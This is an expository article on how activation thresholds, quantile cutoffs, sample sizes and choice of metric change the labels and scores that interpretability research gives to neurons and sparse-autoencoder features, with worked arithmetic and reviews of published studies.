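# How activation thresholds, quantile cutoffs and example counts change interpretability findings

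## Where interpretability research sets cutoffs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute. The usual way to study one part is to run a large collection of text or images through the network, note which inputs make that part active, and look for what those inputs have in common. Researchers then label the part by what it responds to, such as French text or car wheels. To do this, they have to decide how large an activation must be to count, which range of activations to examine, and how many examples to read. They usually take these numbers from convention or from an earlier paper's code. If other reasonable numbers would have produced different labels, some published findings are less reliable than they seem.

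### Units and sparse autoencoders

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every neuron in the model has a numerical value at each token, called its activation. In image networks, a neuron has an activation at each position in the picture. A "unit" is anything inside a network that has one such value per input, whether a neuron or something researchers constructed afterwards.

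Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several things, and the passages that activate them can have no obvious connection. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give the standard explanation, superposition, in which a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so several concepts have to share the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activations at one layer, a vector $x$, and rewrites them as a much longer vector $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature. The word is only a name for a coordinate, and a feature may turn out to have no meaning that anyone can state. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the basic version as

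$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

The encoder ($W_E$, $b_E$) computes one weighted sum per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero. The decoder ($W_D$, $b_D$) then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that remain. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activation as such, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the share of features active on any one input at typically under 1%, in SAEs that have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Nobody can read through the examples for that many features by hand, so researchers have language models do the reading.

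### One feature through the pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of this procedure from the research group EleutherAI. One feature illustrated in the paper is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

Paulo and colleagues began by running the model over 10 million tokens from a public data set, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recording the feature's activation at each token. Karvonen and colleagues used 2 million tokens in stretches of 128. Corpus size and stretch length matter most for rare features. A smaller corpus contains fewer examples of them, and a feature that depends on a long run of earlier text may never activate in a short stretch.

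Paulo and colleagues choose 40 example passages of 32 tokens each from different quantiles of the feature's activation distribution, so that the examples include weak activations as well as strong ones. They mark the active tokens in each passage with delimiters and list their strengths after the passage. Marking tokens requires a firing threshold, the value above which a unit counts as active. Not all researchers use zero, the obvious threshold for an SAE feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which details the SAEBench procedure, gives the threshold as 1% of the feature's maximum activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 10% of the maximum. With a higher threshold, fewer tokens are marked, so the language model may describe a narrower pattern.

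That language model, the explainer, reads the marked passages and writes a short explanation. For the feature above, the explanation opens with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns and reversals. Researchers can also limit the explanation's length. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* allows at most 20 words.

A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so a second language model, the scorer, tests it by predicting the feature's behaviour from the explanation alone. There are three common ways to run this test.

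Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts how active the unit will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually simulate only a few passages, some from the unit's strongest activations and some chosen at random (top-and-random sampling). Paulo and colleagues point out that this biases the sample towards the strongest activations, and that researchers accept the bias because the method reduces variance with little compute.

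In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is how often it is right. Because some of the passages are inactive, an explanation can fail by being too narrow, so that it covers a small share of the feature's active inputs (low recall), or too broad, so that the feature is active on a small share of the inputs that match it (low precision).

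In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and has to judge which passages are highlighted correctly. An explanation that names the right words but misses the context they occur in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Researchers also choose how many passages to test and how to select them. In their comparisons of methods, Paulo and colleagues score each feature on 100 active passages, ten from each activation decile (one tenth of the nonzero activations, sorted by strength), and on 100 inactive ones. Karvonen and colleagues use 14 passages: the 2 strongest, 2 drawn with probability proportional to activation, and 10 random ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active passages and four inactive ones, so its measured recall for each feature can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

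A feature's interpretability can also be scored without an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that choices in generating explanations can influence the scores, and proposes intruder detection as one alternative. A judge sees several passages that activate the feature, plus one that does not belong, and has to pick out the odd one. This removes the explainer and its settings, but someone still has to choose which passages to show.

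### Three kinds of cutoff

Researchers set some of these cutoffs in the SAE, some in the measurement, and some in the final judgment of the results. Some are easier to check than others. Changing a cutoff for the final judgment requires recounting the results, changing a measurement cutoff requires rerunning the analysis, and changing a cutoff in the SAE often requires training another SAE.

ReLU puts the SAE's cutoff at zero, so a feature is active whenever its weighted sum is positive. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values at each token and set the rest to zero. The same weighted sum can therefore make a feature active at one token and inactive at another where more features have larger values. BatchTopK SAEs rank values across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ is the average number of active features per token, and some tokens can have more than others. After training, they usually replace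 the ranking with a single threshold estimated from the training batches. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, set values below it to zero and leave larger values unchanged.

Researchers train SAEs at widely varying sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active features per token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable explanation scores are, mainly uses BatchTopK SAEs at $k = 160$. Activations below an SAE's cutoff become exactly zero, so no firing threshold chosen later can recover them.

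Measurement cutoffs determine what researchers count once the SAE has produced its output, and the simplest is a fixed value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known, treats any activation above zero as firing and counts a feature as dead if it never fires in the evaluation set. Van der Ben and colleagues evaluate a feature only if its maximum activation over the corpus exceeds 0.1 in the language model Pythia-160M, or 100 in the larger Apertus-8B. The second cutoff is a thousand times higher because activations in the two models differ in scale, so a raw value chosen for one model cannot simply be reused for another.

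A cutoff set at a fraction of the maximum adjusts for scale, but it depends on the single largest activation in the corpus. One outlier raises the cutoff for every other token, and a larger corpus is more likely to contain one. Zhang and Wang raise this objection to an older practice of sorting activations into ten bins scaled by the maximum, where activations of clearly different sizes can end up in the same bin. They instead use quantiles to split each feature's distribution into low, medium and high groups. The scorer has to put three examples, one from each group, in the right order.

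Quantile cutoffs have a longer history in work on images. *Network Dissection* (2017), a study of units in image classifiers, sets each unit's threshold so that 0.5% of its activations, across all positions in all images, exceed it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses the top 1%, which doubles the area that counts as active. Applying the same quantile to every unit makes them all active equally often, whatever they respond to.

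Researchers also choose how many activations a feature needs before they study it. Van der Ben and colleagues aim for the ten strongest examples but accept features with as few as one, so some of their explanations rest on less evidence than others. *ScopeSAE* (2026) labels features "interpretable features" if they pass an activation threshold and a filter on the number of contexts. A language model then scores 100 of them for interpretability, so the features already have the label that the score is supposed to test.

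Verdict cutoffs turn a score into a category. *Network Dissection* scores a unit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit's active region overlaps a region people have labelled with a concept, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The unit counts as a detector for the concept if IoU exceeds 0.04. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions reaches 0.7. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, calls a feature interpretable if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time.

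### Published settings and the reasons for them

The pipelines that use written explanations share a general design, but their numbers are far apart.

| Work | What counts as active | Examples for writing the explanation | Examples for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | Top 0.5% of a unit's activations | None; uses human-labelled image regions | The whole labelled data set |
| Paulo and colleagues | Any nonzero activation | 40, from across the range | 100 active (ten per decile), 100 inactive |
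| Karvonen and colleagues | Above 1% of the feature's maximum | 10 strongest, 5 weighted by activation | 2 strongest, 2 weighted, 10 random |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Feature's maximum above 0.1 or 100, depending on the model | 10 strongest | 10 strongest, 10 inactive (detection) |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | Above 10% of the feature's maximum (for highlighting) | 10 documents, from across the range | 50 documents |
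| Zhang and Wang | Low, medium and high groups by quantile | A small set of strong activations | Sets of three, one from each group |

Papers that name the same method do not always use the same settings. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes its example selection as following SAEBench's defaults, but it lists 10 weighted scoring passages and 2 random ones, where SAEBench has 2 and 10. This may be an error in the write-up. If not, 12 of its 14 passages were chosen for their activation, compared with 4 of 14 in SAEBench, and the two scores are hardly comparable. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of writing explanations and gives the explainer the top 5 examples in one, the top 20 in another and the top 10 in its own. The first two methods come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The 20-example version is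 Neuronpedia's implementation of a method by Paulo and colleagues, whose own pipeline shows 40 examples and does not restrict them to the strongest.

Some of these settings come with reasons, most explicitly the Boltz-1 verdict, which requires a judge to spot the intruder in at least half the trials. Each trial has four genuine passages and one intruder, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and each feature gets at least 24 trials. A judge who guessed would reach 50% on 24 trials with a probability of at most one in a thousand. The released code also stores a laxer verdict, $p < 0.05$ against chance, so readers can compare the two. The 50% cutoff makes luck an unlikely explanation, but no significance test can settle whether spotting the intruder half the time is enough to call a feature interpretable.

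Zhang and Wang support their 0.7 threshold by repeating the redundancy analysis at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Paulo and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that change one choice at a time) on the source, number and length of the examples. They say they chose 32-token passages because longer ones would mean showing fewer examples or paying for a much more powerful explainer.

Other papers mostly choose their cutoffs to follow precedent and limit computation. Van der Ben and colleagues call ten examples standard, cite earlier work on the effect of that choice, and say that ten keeps computation feasible. They did check that their activation thresholds left enough active passages. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every evaluation to finish within one to two hours per SAE, which explains the small test but not the particular split of 2, 2 and 10. Limited computing resources are a good reason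 to stop at ten examples, but they don't show whether twenty would have led to the same explanation.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 in *Network Dissection* "surprisingly low" and objects that it comes without further explanation. At that threshold, a unit is on the borderline of counting as a detector when its active region and the labelled region overlap in only 4% of the area they cover together.

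## How a cutoff changes a score: arithmetic and tests on units of known function

Whether an IoU of 0.04 is low depends partly on the activation threshold used to compute it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of inputs that count as active but doesn't change which inputs match the explanation, so the overlap between the two sets can change a lot. Much of this effect is arithmetic, and an invented example shows roughly how large it can be.

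### Two explanations of one feature

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a unit is active and $C$ the set of inputs that match an explanation. Four common scores compare these sets:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either of them is low. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. Some papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept, instead of treating the explanation as a prediction about the unit. This swaps the names "recall" and "precision" but does not change F1 or IoU.

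Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of 1,000,000 passages. Concept C, say "red wine", occurs in 5,000 passages, including 950 of the 1,000 that activate the feature most strongly, 3,000 of the top 4,000, and 4,000 of all 10,000 active passages. A broader concept D, say "wine", occurs in 20,000 passages, including all of the top 1,000, 3,700 of the top 4,000, and 9,000 of all 10,000 active passages.

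| Passages counted as active | Recall (C / D) | Precision (C / D) | F1 (C / D) | IoU (C / D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.05 |
| Top 4,000 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.18 |
| All 10,000 | 0.40 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.43 |

C covers 95% of the top 1,000 passages but 40% of all active passages. As the cutoff drops, C's precision improves and its recall gets worse, so its F1 rises and then falls. By IoU, C is the better explanation at the highest cutoff, and D is better at a cutoff of zero. Two researchers could therefore use the same feature, passages and score, count everything correctly, and still label the feature differently.

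Lowering the threshold can never reduce precision, because the matching passages stay the same and more of them become active. Recall can rise or fall, and it falls for C because C is concentrated among the strongest activations.

IoU also has a ceiling that depends only on the sizes of the two sets. Their intersection cannot be larger than the smaller set, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

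$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(|A|, |C|)}{\max(|A|, |C|)}$$

For D and the top 1,000 passages, the ceiling is 1,000/20,000, or 0.05. D reaches it, so its very low score at this cutoff is the best that any concept of its size could get. With the top 0.5% cutoff of *Network Dissection*, a concept that covers 10% of the image area also has a ceiling of 0.05, and one that covers more than 12.5% can never reach the verdict threshold of 0.04. A concept that covers 0.5% of the area has a ceiling of 1, so 0.04 is a low threshold for it.

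### Test sets with too many active passages

In detection, researchers often test an explanation on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but most features are active on far fewer than half of passages. Suppose a scorer marks 80% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones as active. On 100 passages of each kind, it marks 80 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a precision of 0.89. If the feature is instead active on 0.1% of 1,000,000 passages, the scorer marks 800 of the 1,000 active passages and 99,900 inactive ones. Precision falls below 0.01, even though the explanation and scorer are the same.

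*Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out how F1 depends on this mix. If a share $r$ of the passages is active,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + \frac{1-r}{r}\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}$$

where TPR is the share of active passages that the scorer marks as active (0.8 here), FNR is the share it misses (0.2), and FPR is the share of inactive passages it wrongly marks (0.1).

| Share of passages that are active | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
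|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. The firing threshold also matters because it determines how many passages are active. In the wine example, lowering the threshold to include all 10,000 passages instead of only the top 1,000 raises the active share from 0.1% to 1%. Precision would rise about ninefold even if the scorer's error rates stayed the same.

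*Steering LLMs?* proposes a calibrated F1, which fixes $r$ at one reference value for every comparison. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports frequency-adjusted F1 scores for detection and fuzzing because firing rates differ by many orders of magnitude between features. A fixed reference value makes features comparable, but the score depends on which value is chosen. The scorer above gets 0.84 with a reference of 50% and 0.14 with 1%.

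When a test set has unequal numbers of active and inactive passages, a scorer can also get high plain accuracy without using the explanation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* analyzes the words in explanations only for features with a detection score above 0.7. If 12 of its 14 test passages are active, as its write-up suggests, a scorer that called every passage active would pass that cutoff with 0.86. With SAEBench's mix, a scorer that called every passage inactive would also pass, with about 0.71.

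### How many passages a score needs

A score on a sample of passages is an estimate, and its standard error depends on the number of passages. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent passages,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true accuracy is 0.8, the standard error is 0.11 on 14 passages and 0.03 on 200. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the score on 14 passages could easily fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Halving the standard error requires four times as many passages. To tell an explanation with an accuracy of 0.80 from one with 0.85, a researcher needs about 440 passages for each, or fewer if both explanations are tested on the same passages.

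Small tests are much less of a problem when scores are averaged over many features. With 14 passages for each of 1,000 features, the sampling error of the mean score is around 0.003. A test of this size can compare two SAEs well enough, but it gives little information about any single feature.

The standard error formula breaks down for scores near 0 and 1. If a scorer gets four out of four passages right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that four passages leave no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same result would run from 0.51 to 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports Wilson intervals for its word frequencies alongside the simpler kind.

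More passages reduce random error, but they don't help much if the sampling method rarely picks the passages on which an explanation fails. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in the explanations that Bills and colleagues had generated for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues had simulated activations on only ten passages per neuron, five top-activating and five random. About 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of them.

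To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that matched each explanation, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. All of these neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so this result does not show that the original scores are useless over their full range.

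Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The five top passages all contain "2000", so the score can detect the error only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $q$ of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the probability of this is $1 - (1 - q)^5$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the probability is about 0.5%, and the explanation would get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

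Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, as in the bottom row of the wine example. A higher threshold might have raised the recall of 0.50, but it could not have raised the precision of 0.64, because fewer of the matching sentences would have counted as active.

### Testing the metrics on damaged labels

Every score so far has some weakness, so researchers need a way to choose between them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics, mostly on units whose function they already knew. An output unit of an image classifier, for example, is meant to recognise one particular class. In their framework, a metric computes a number from two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the unit's activations and the other records whether the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues damaged the concept list and checked whether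 the number went down.

The missing-labels test removes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. The tests use eight sets of real units from image and language models, along with simulated ideal units that are active exactly when the concept is present.

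Accuracy failed both the extra-labels test and the missing-labels test. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, because a broader explanation still covers everything the original one did. Precision fell for only 46% of real units in the missing-labels test. When labels are removed at random, the unit is active on about the same share of the remaining labeled examples, so precision is as likely to go up as down.

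Ideal units show that accuracy changes little when a rare concept is mislabeled. If a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels creates errors on another $\gamma$ of the inputs, so accuracy falls by $\gamma$, which is just 0.001 for a unit active on one input in a thousand. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5 while recall stays at 1, so F1 falls by a third no matter how rare the concept is.

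Five metrics passed on average over the eight sets: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). For the output units of one scene classifier, however, F1 fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. The cutoff may be the reason. If a unit counts as active on far fewer inputs than have the concept, F1 is close to twice the recall, and recall hardly changes when labels are missing.

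The inputs that a real broader concept adds tend to resemble the original ones, unlike inputs given extra labels at random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test for one ImageNet classifier, using real parent categories. The same metrics passed, although some of the failing ones did noticeably better.

### What top-and-random sampling does to correlation

When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on all inputs, it easily passed the extra-labels test: its score fell for 99.9% of units. When they used top-and-random sampling instead, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs, the score fell for only 60.3% of units.

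The formula for the "2001" example, with 25 random inputs in place of 5, explains most of this. If the extra labels fall on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, the probability that the random half of the sample contains at least one of them is $1 - (1 - \gamma)^{25}$. This is 93% for $\gamma$ = 10%, 22% for 1% and 2.5% for 0.1%. In the simulations with ideal units, the score fell in 93%, 23% and 3% of cases. In the remaining cases, the sample contained none of the wrong labels, so the problem is the sample rather than correlation itself.

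Top-and-random sampling also does worse in a more practical test. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every unit of known function with every candidate concept and measured how consistently each metric scored the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets close to 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation got 0.877 on all inputs but only 0.661 with top-and-random sampling, which is below even recall's 0.672.

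Labelling every input would avoid sampling bias, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that human raters would cost about $600 for a single explanation of a single neuron. A small uniform sample costs less but often contains no example of a rare concept. The paper therefore uses importance sampling, which oversamples inputs according to the neuron's activation and an inexpensive image model's guess about whether the concept is present. It then gives each oversampled input a correspondingly smaller weight, which corrects the bias that top-and-random sampling leaves in.

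This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. With 90 images per neuron and two raters per image, the estimates still have an expected error of 12% to 16% of the true correlation, depending on how the ratings are combined. That range comes from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the error may be larger for vaguer explanations. In the full study of 200 neurons, the best of five explanation methods had an average correlation of only about 0.19.

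### Choosing the top fraction

F1, IoU and the other binary metrics still need an activation cutoff. Oikarinen and colleagues count the top fraction $\alpha$ of a unit's activations as active. For each metric and setting, they try several values of $\alpha$ on a random 5% of the units and keep the one that ranks the known concepts best. They then report results on the other 95%.

Even with this tuning, F1 and IoU reached 0.814 in the ranking test, compared with 0.877 for correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because a yes-or-no activation discards information and because it is hard to find one $\alpha$ that works well for all neurons.

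The second reason follows from the IoU ceiling. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1%. A perfect unit for a concept present in 0.1% of images can reach an IoU of 1, but if the concept is present in 1% of images, the correct explanation cannot score above 0.1, and a narrower, wrong explanation can score higher. If $\alpha$ is 1% instead, the rarer concept is the one capped at 0.1.

The ImageNet results of Oikarinen and colleagues fit this account. With 1,000 output units for classes that each make up 0.1% of the images, F1 and IoU ranked the concepts almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. After they added 400 units for broader categories of different sizes, the score fell to 0.876. Some of that drop does not come from $\alpha$, because the new categories also make the task harder. Correlation, which has no cutoff, also fell, from nearly 1 to 0.940.

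The tuning requires knowing the right answer for some units, and nobody knows it for hidden units. For those, Oikarinen and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5% and treated the concept with the highest IoU at that cutoff as "correct". The labels used in their hidden-unit results therefore depend partly on the cutoff.

Researchers with labelled data can instead tune the cutoff for each concept. *ConceptScope* (2025) finds the feature that best matches a visual attribute by AUPRC and then sets the threshold that gives the highest F1. In the wine example, if we choose the best of the three cutoffs for each concept, C scores higher, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.60 for D. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also matches features to concepts by their highest F1, but it first converts activations to on or off, and changing that conversion can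 change the match.

### Scores without an activation cutoff

The usual metric that, in principle, needs no activation cutoff is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example has a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The result still depends on which list supplies the positives.

The metric that Oikarinen and colleagues call AUC divides the inputs into active and inactive at the top $\alpha$ and then compares their concept labels, so it still depends on the cutoff. Their "inverse AUC" avoids the cutoff by dividing the inputs by concept and comparing their raw activations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses this second kind of AUC to choose labels for neurons. In one of its comparisons, the label with the highest AUC is "ocean", while the one with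 the highest IoU is "car". *CoSy* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating explanations of neurons, describes this second kind of AUC as non-parametric.

AUPRC has the same ambiguity. The version that passed both tests uses the top $\alpha$ to decide which inputs are active, and the threshold it varies is the one on the concept values. With yes-or-no concept labels there is almost nothing to vary, and the area reduces to

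$$\text{recall} \times \text{precision} + (1 - \text{recall}) \times \text{share of inputs that are active}$$

For concept C in the wine example, this gives 0.18, 0.45 and 0.33 at the three cutoffs, so the score rises and then falls, as F1 does.

| Metric | Needs an activation cutoff | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Yes | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
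| AUC | Yes | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUPRC | Yes | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| Inverse AUC | No | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.757 |
| Inverse AUPRC | No | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| Correlation | No | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |

A metric without a cutoff can still fail the missing-labels test, as inverse AUC does. When half the labels of a rare concept are removed, the inputs that remain labeled still have higher activations than nearly all the others, so the score barely falls. For an ideal unit active on 1% of inputs, it drops by only 0.0025. Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC borderline because it fails for ideal units that are active on half of all inputs.

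In *SynthSAEBench*, errors on rare features again barely lower AUC. Simple classifiers trained to detect the true features in its artificial data have an average AUC of 0.9999 and an accuracy of 0.9998, but a lower F1 of 0.974.

AUC does fall slightly when labels are wrong, so whether it passes depends on the size of fall that Oikarinen and colleagues require, which is itself a cutoff. In the extra-labels test on one ImageNet classifier, AUC met the standard requirement of a 0.001 fall for 29% of units. With a requirement of 0.0001 it was 85%, and with 0.01 it was 12%. They argue that the fall shrinks towards zero as concepts get rarer, so AUC will eventually fail any fixed requirement, whereas the fall in F1 stays at a third. Their conclusion also makes practical sense, because on 200 passages the sampling error of an accuracy score is about 0.03, which would hide a difference of 0.001.

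However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) rejects the common claim that AUPRC is generally better than AUC when positives are rare. It shows that both areas average over all thresholds of the predicting variable but weight them differently. AUC counts all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores. The paper argues that the choice between them should depend on which mistakes matter. For explanations, that means deciding whether an error among a unit's strongest activations is worse than one among its weak activations. Setting a firing threshold is a cruder way to make the same choice.

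Correlation and cosine similarity were the only metrics that passed both tests without an activation cutoff. However, when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity's ranking score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

Correlation still depends on the size of the activations. If all 10,000 active passages in the wine example have the same activation, D has the higher correlation, 0.63 against 0.56. If the top 1,000 passages instead have an activation of 10, the next 3,000 have 3 and the rest have 1, C has the higher correlation, 0.64 against 0.45, although the feature is active on the same passages.

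## What units respond to at different activation strengths

In the hypothetical wine example, "red wine" best described the strongest activations and "wine" best described the whole range. Several groups have looked for the same pattern in real units by splitting the activation range into parts and examining each separately. Labels often change with activation strength. It is harder to tell whether weak activations mean anything, because a network can use activations that fit no description.

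### Image neurons in five ranges

*Network Dissection* considers only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations and labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU there. Compositional Explanations (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps this cutoff but allows logical formulas as labels, such as "cat OR dog". It builds formulas one concept at a time and extends only the best few at each step.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied this method to the rest of the range. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, to sort each neuron's nonzero activations into five clusters, from the weakest (cluster 1) to the strongest (cluster 5). For each cluster, they searched for the formula of three concepts with the highest IoU. Their main experiments use the last layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier.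 The original search took over an hour per neuron for a single range, which may be one reason nobody had done this before. A faster search cut the time to under two minutes.

La Rosa and colleagues report that, in layers with ReLU, weaker activations tend to go with general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and stronger ones with particular objects. The weaker activations also tend to lie around the edges of the objects associated with the stronger ones. One neuron in their study responds to streets in every cluster of activation strength, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Another gets labels involving windmills, closets and amusement parks in different clusters.

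Some of that last pattern could come from the measurement. A late layer's activations form a coarse grid, which researchers have to enlarge to the size of the labelled image. If they interpolate between grid cells, every peak gets a ring of intermediate values around it, whatever the neuron responds to.

When La Rosa and colleagues used 10 or 15 clusters, the method mostly repeated the same labels over more ranges, and under 30% of the labels were new. They preferred clusters to equal slices because a slice boundary can split the activations for a single concept, and the search may then miss the concept in both slices.

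They also relabelled 100 neurons using a single block of top activations and changing only the cutoff, from the top 0.5% to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. As the cutoff dropped, the share of colour labels rose and the share of object labels fell, so a researcher who used the top 20% would describe the same network as more responsive to colour than one who used the top 0.5%.

The IoU ceiling could produce this shift by itself, since a larger active area favours concepts that cover more of the images. La Rosa and colleagues reply that colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. This argument is weaker if the average covers only the images in which a concept occurs, because they sum IoU over the whole data set, and grey or black appears in far more pictures than any one object. They have a better argument from running the same sweep upwards from the weakest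 activations, where ranges of equal size at the two ends gave different mixes of labels. Size can't explain that difference, though it would also arise if the weakest activations were noise.

### Labels that fit anything

The labels for cluster 1 suggest that much of it is noise, at least for these concepts. Many are combinations such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts, every cluster got labels of this kind. They call these default labels. In a sample of 128 neurons from the trained ResNet18, cluster 1 had a default label in 93% of neurons.

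| Range | Average IoU | Default labels | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Cluster 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Cluster 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Cluster 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Cluster 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | | 12.9% |

Cluster 1 has the least informative labels and by far the best IoU. This follows from how IoU treats random overlap. Suppose a range covers a share $a$ of the image area and has no connection with any concept. A label that covers a share $c$ will still overlap with it by chance, and

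$$\text{IoU} = \frac{ac}{a + c - ac}$$

which always rises with $c$. The search therefore picks the largest label it can build, and joining three common colours with OR makes a very large one. If the range covers 30% of the area, a label covering half of it scores 0.23 by chance, more than twice the average for cluster 5. A label covering 5% scores only 0.045.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between methods. The new method has an average IoU of 0.15 across its five clusters, compared with 0.08 for Compositional Explanations, but La Rosa and colleagues note that the first two clusters raise the new method's average. Much of the gain comes from labels that would fit an untrained network, so the two averages alone don't show that explaining the whole range gives better explanations.

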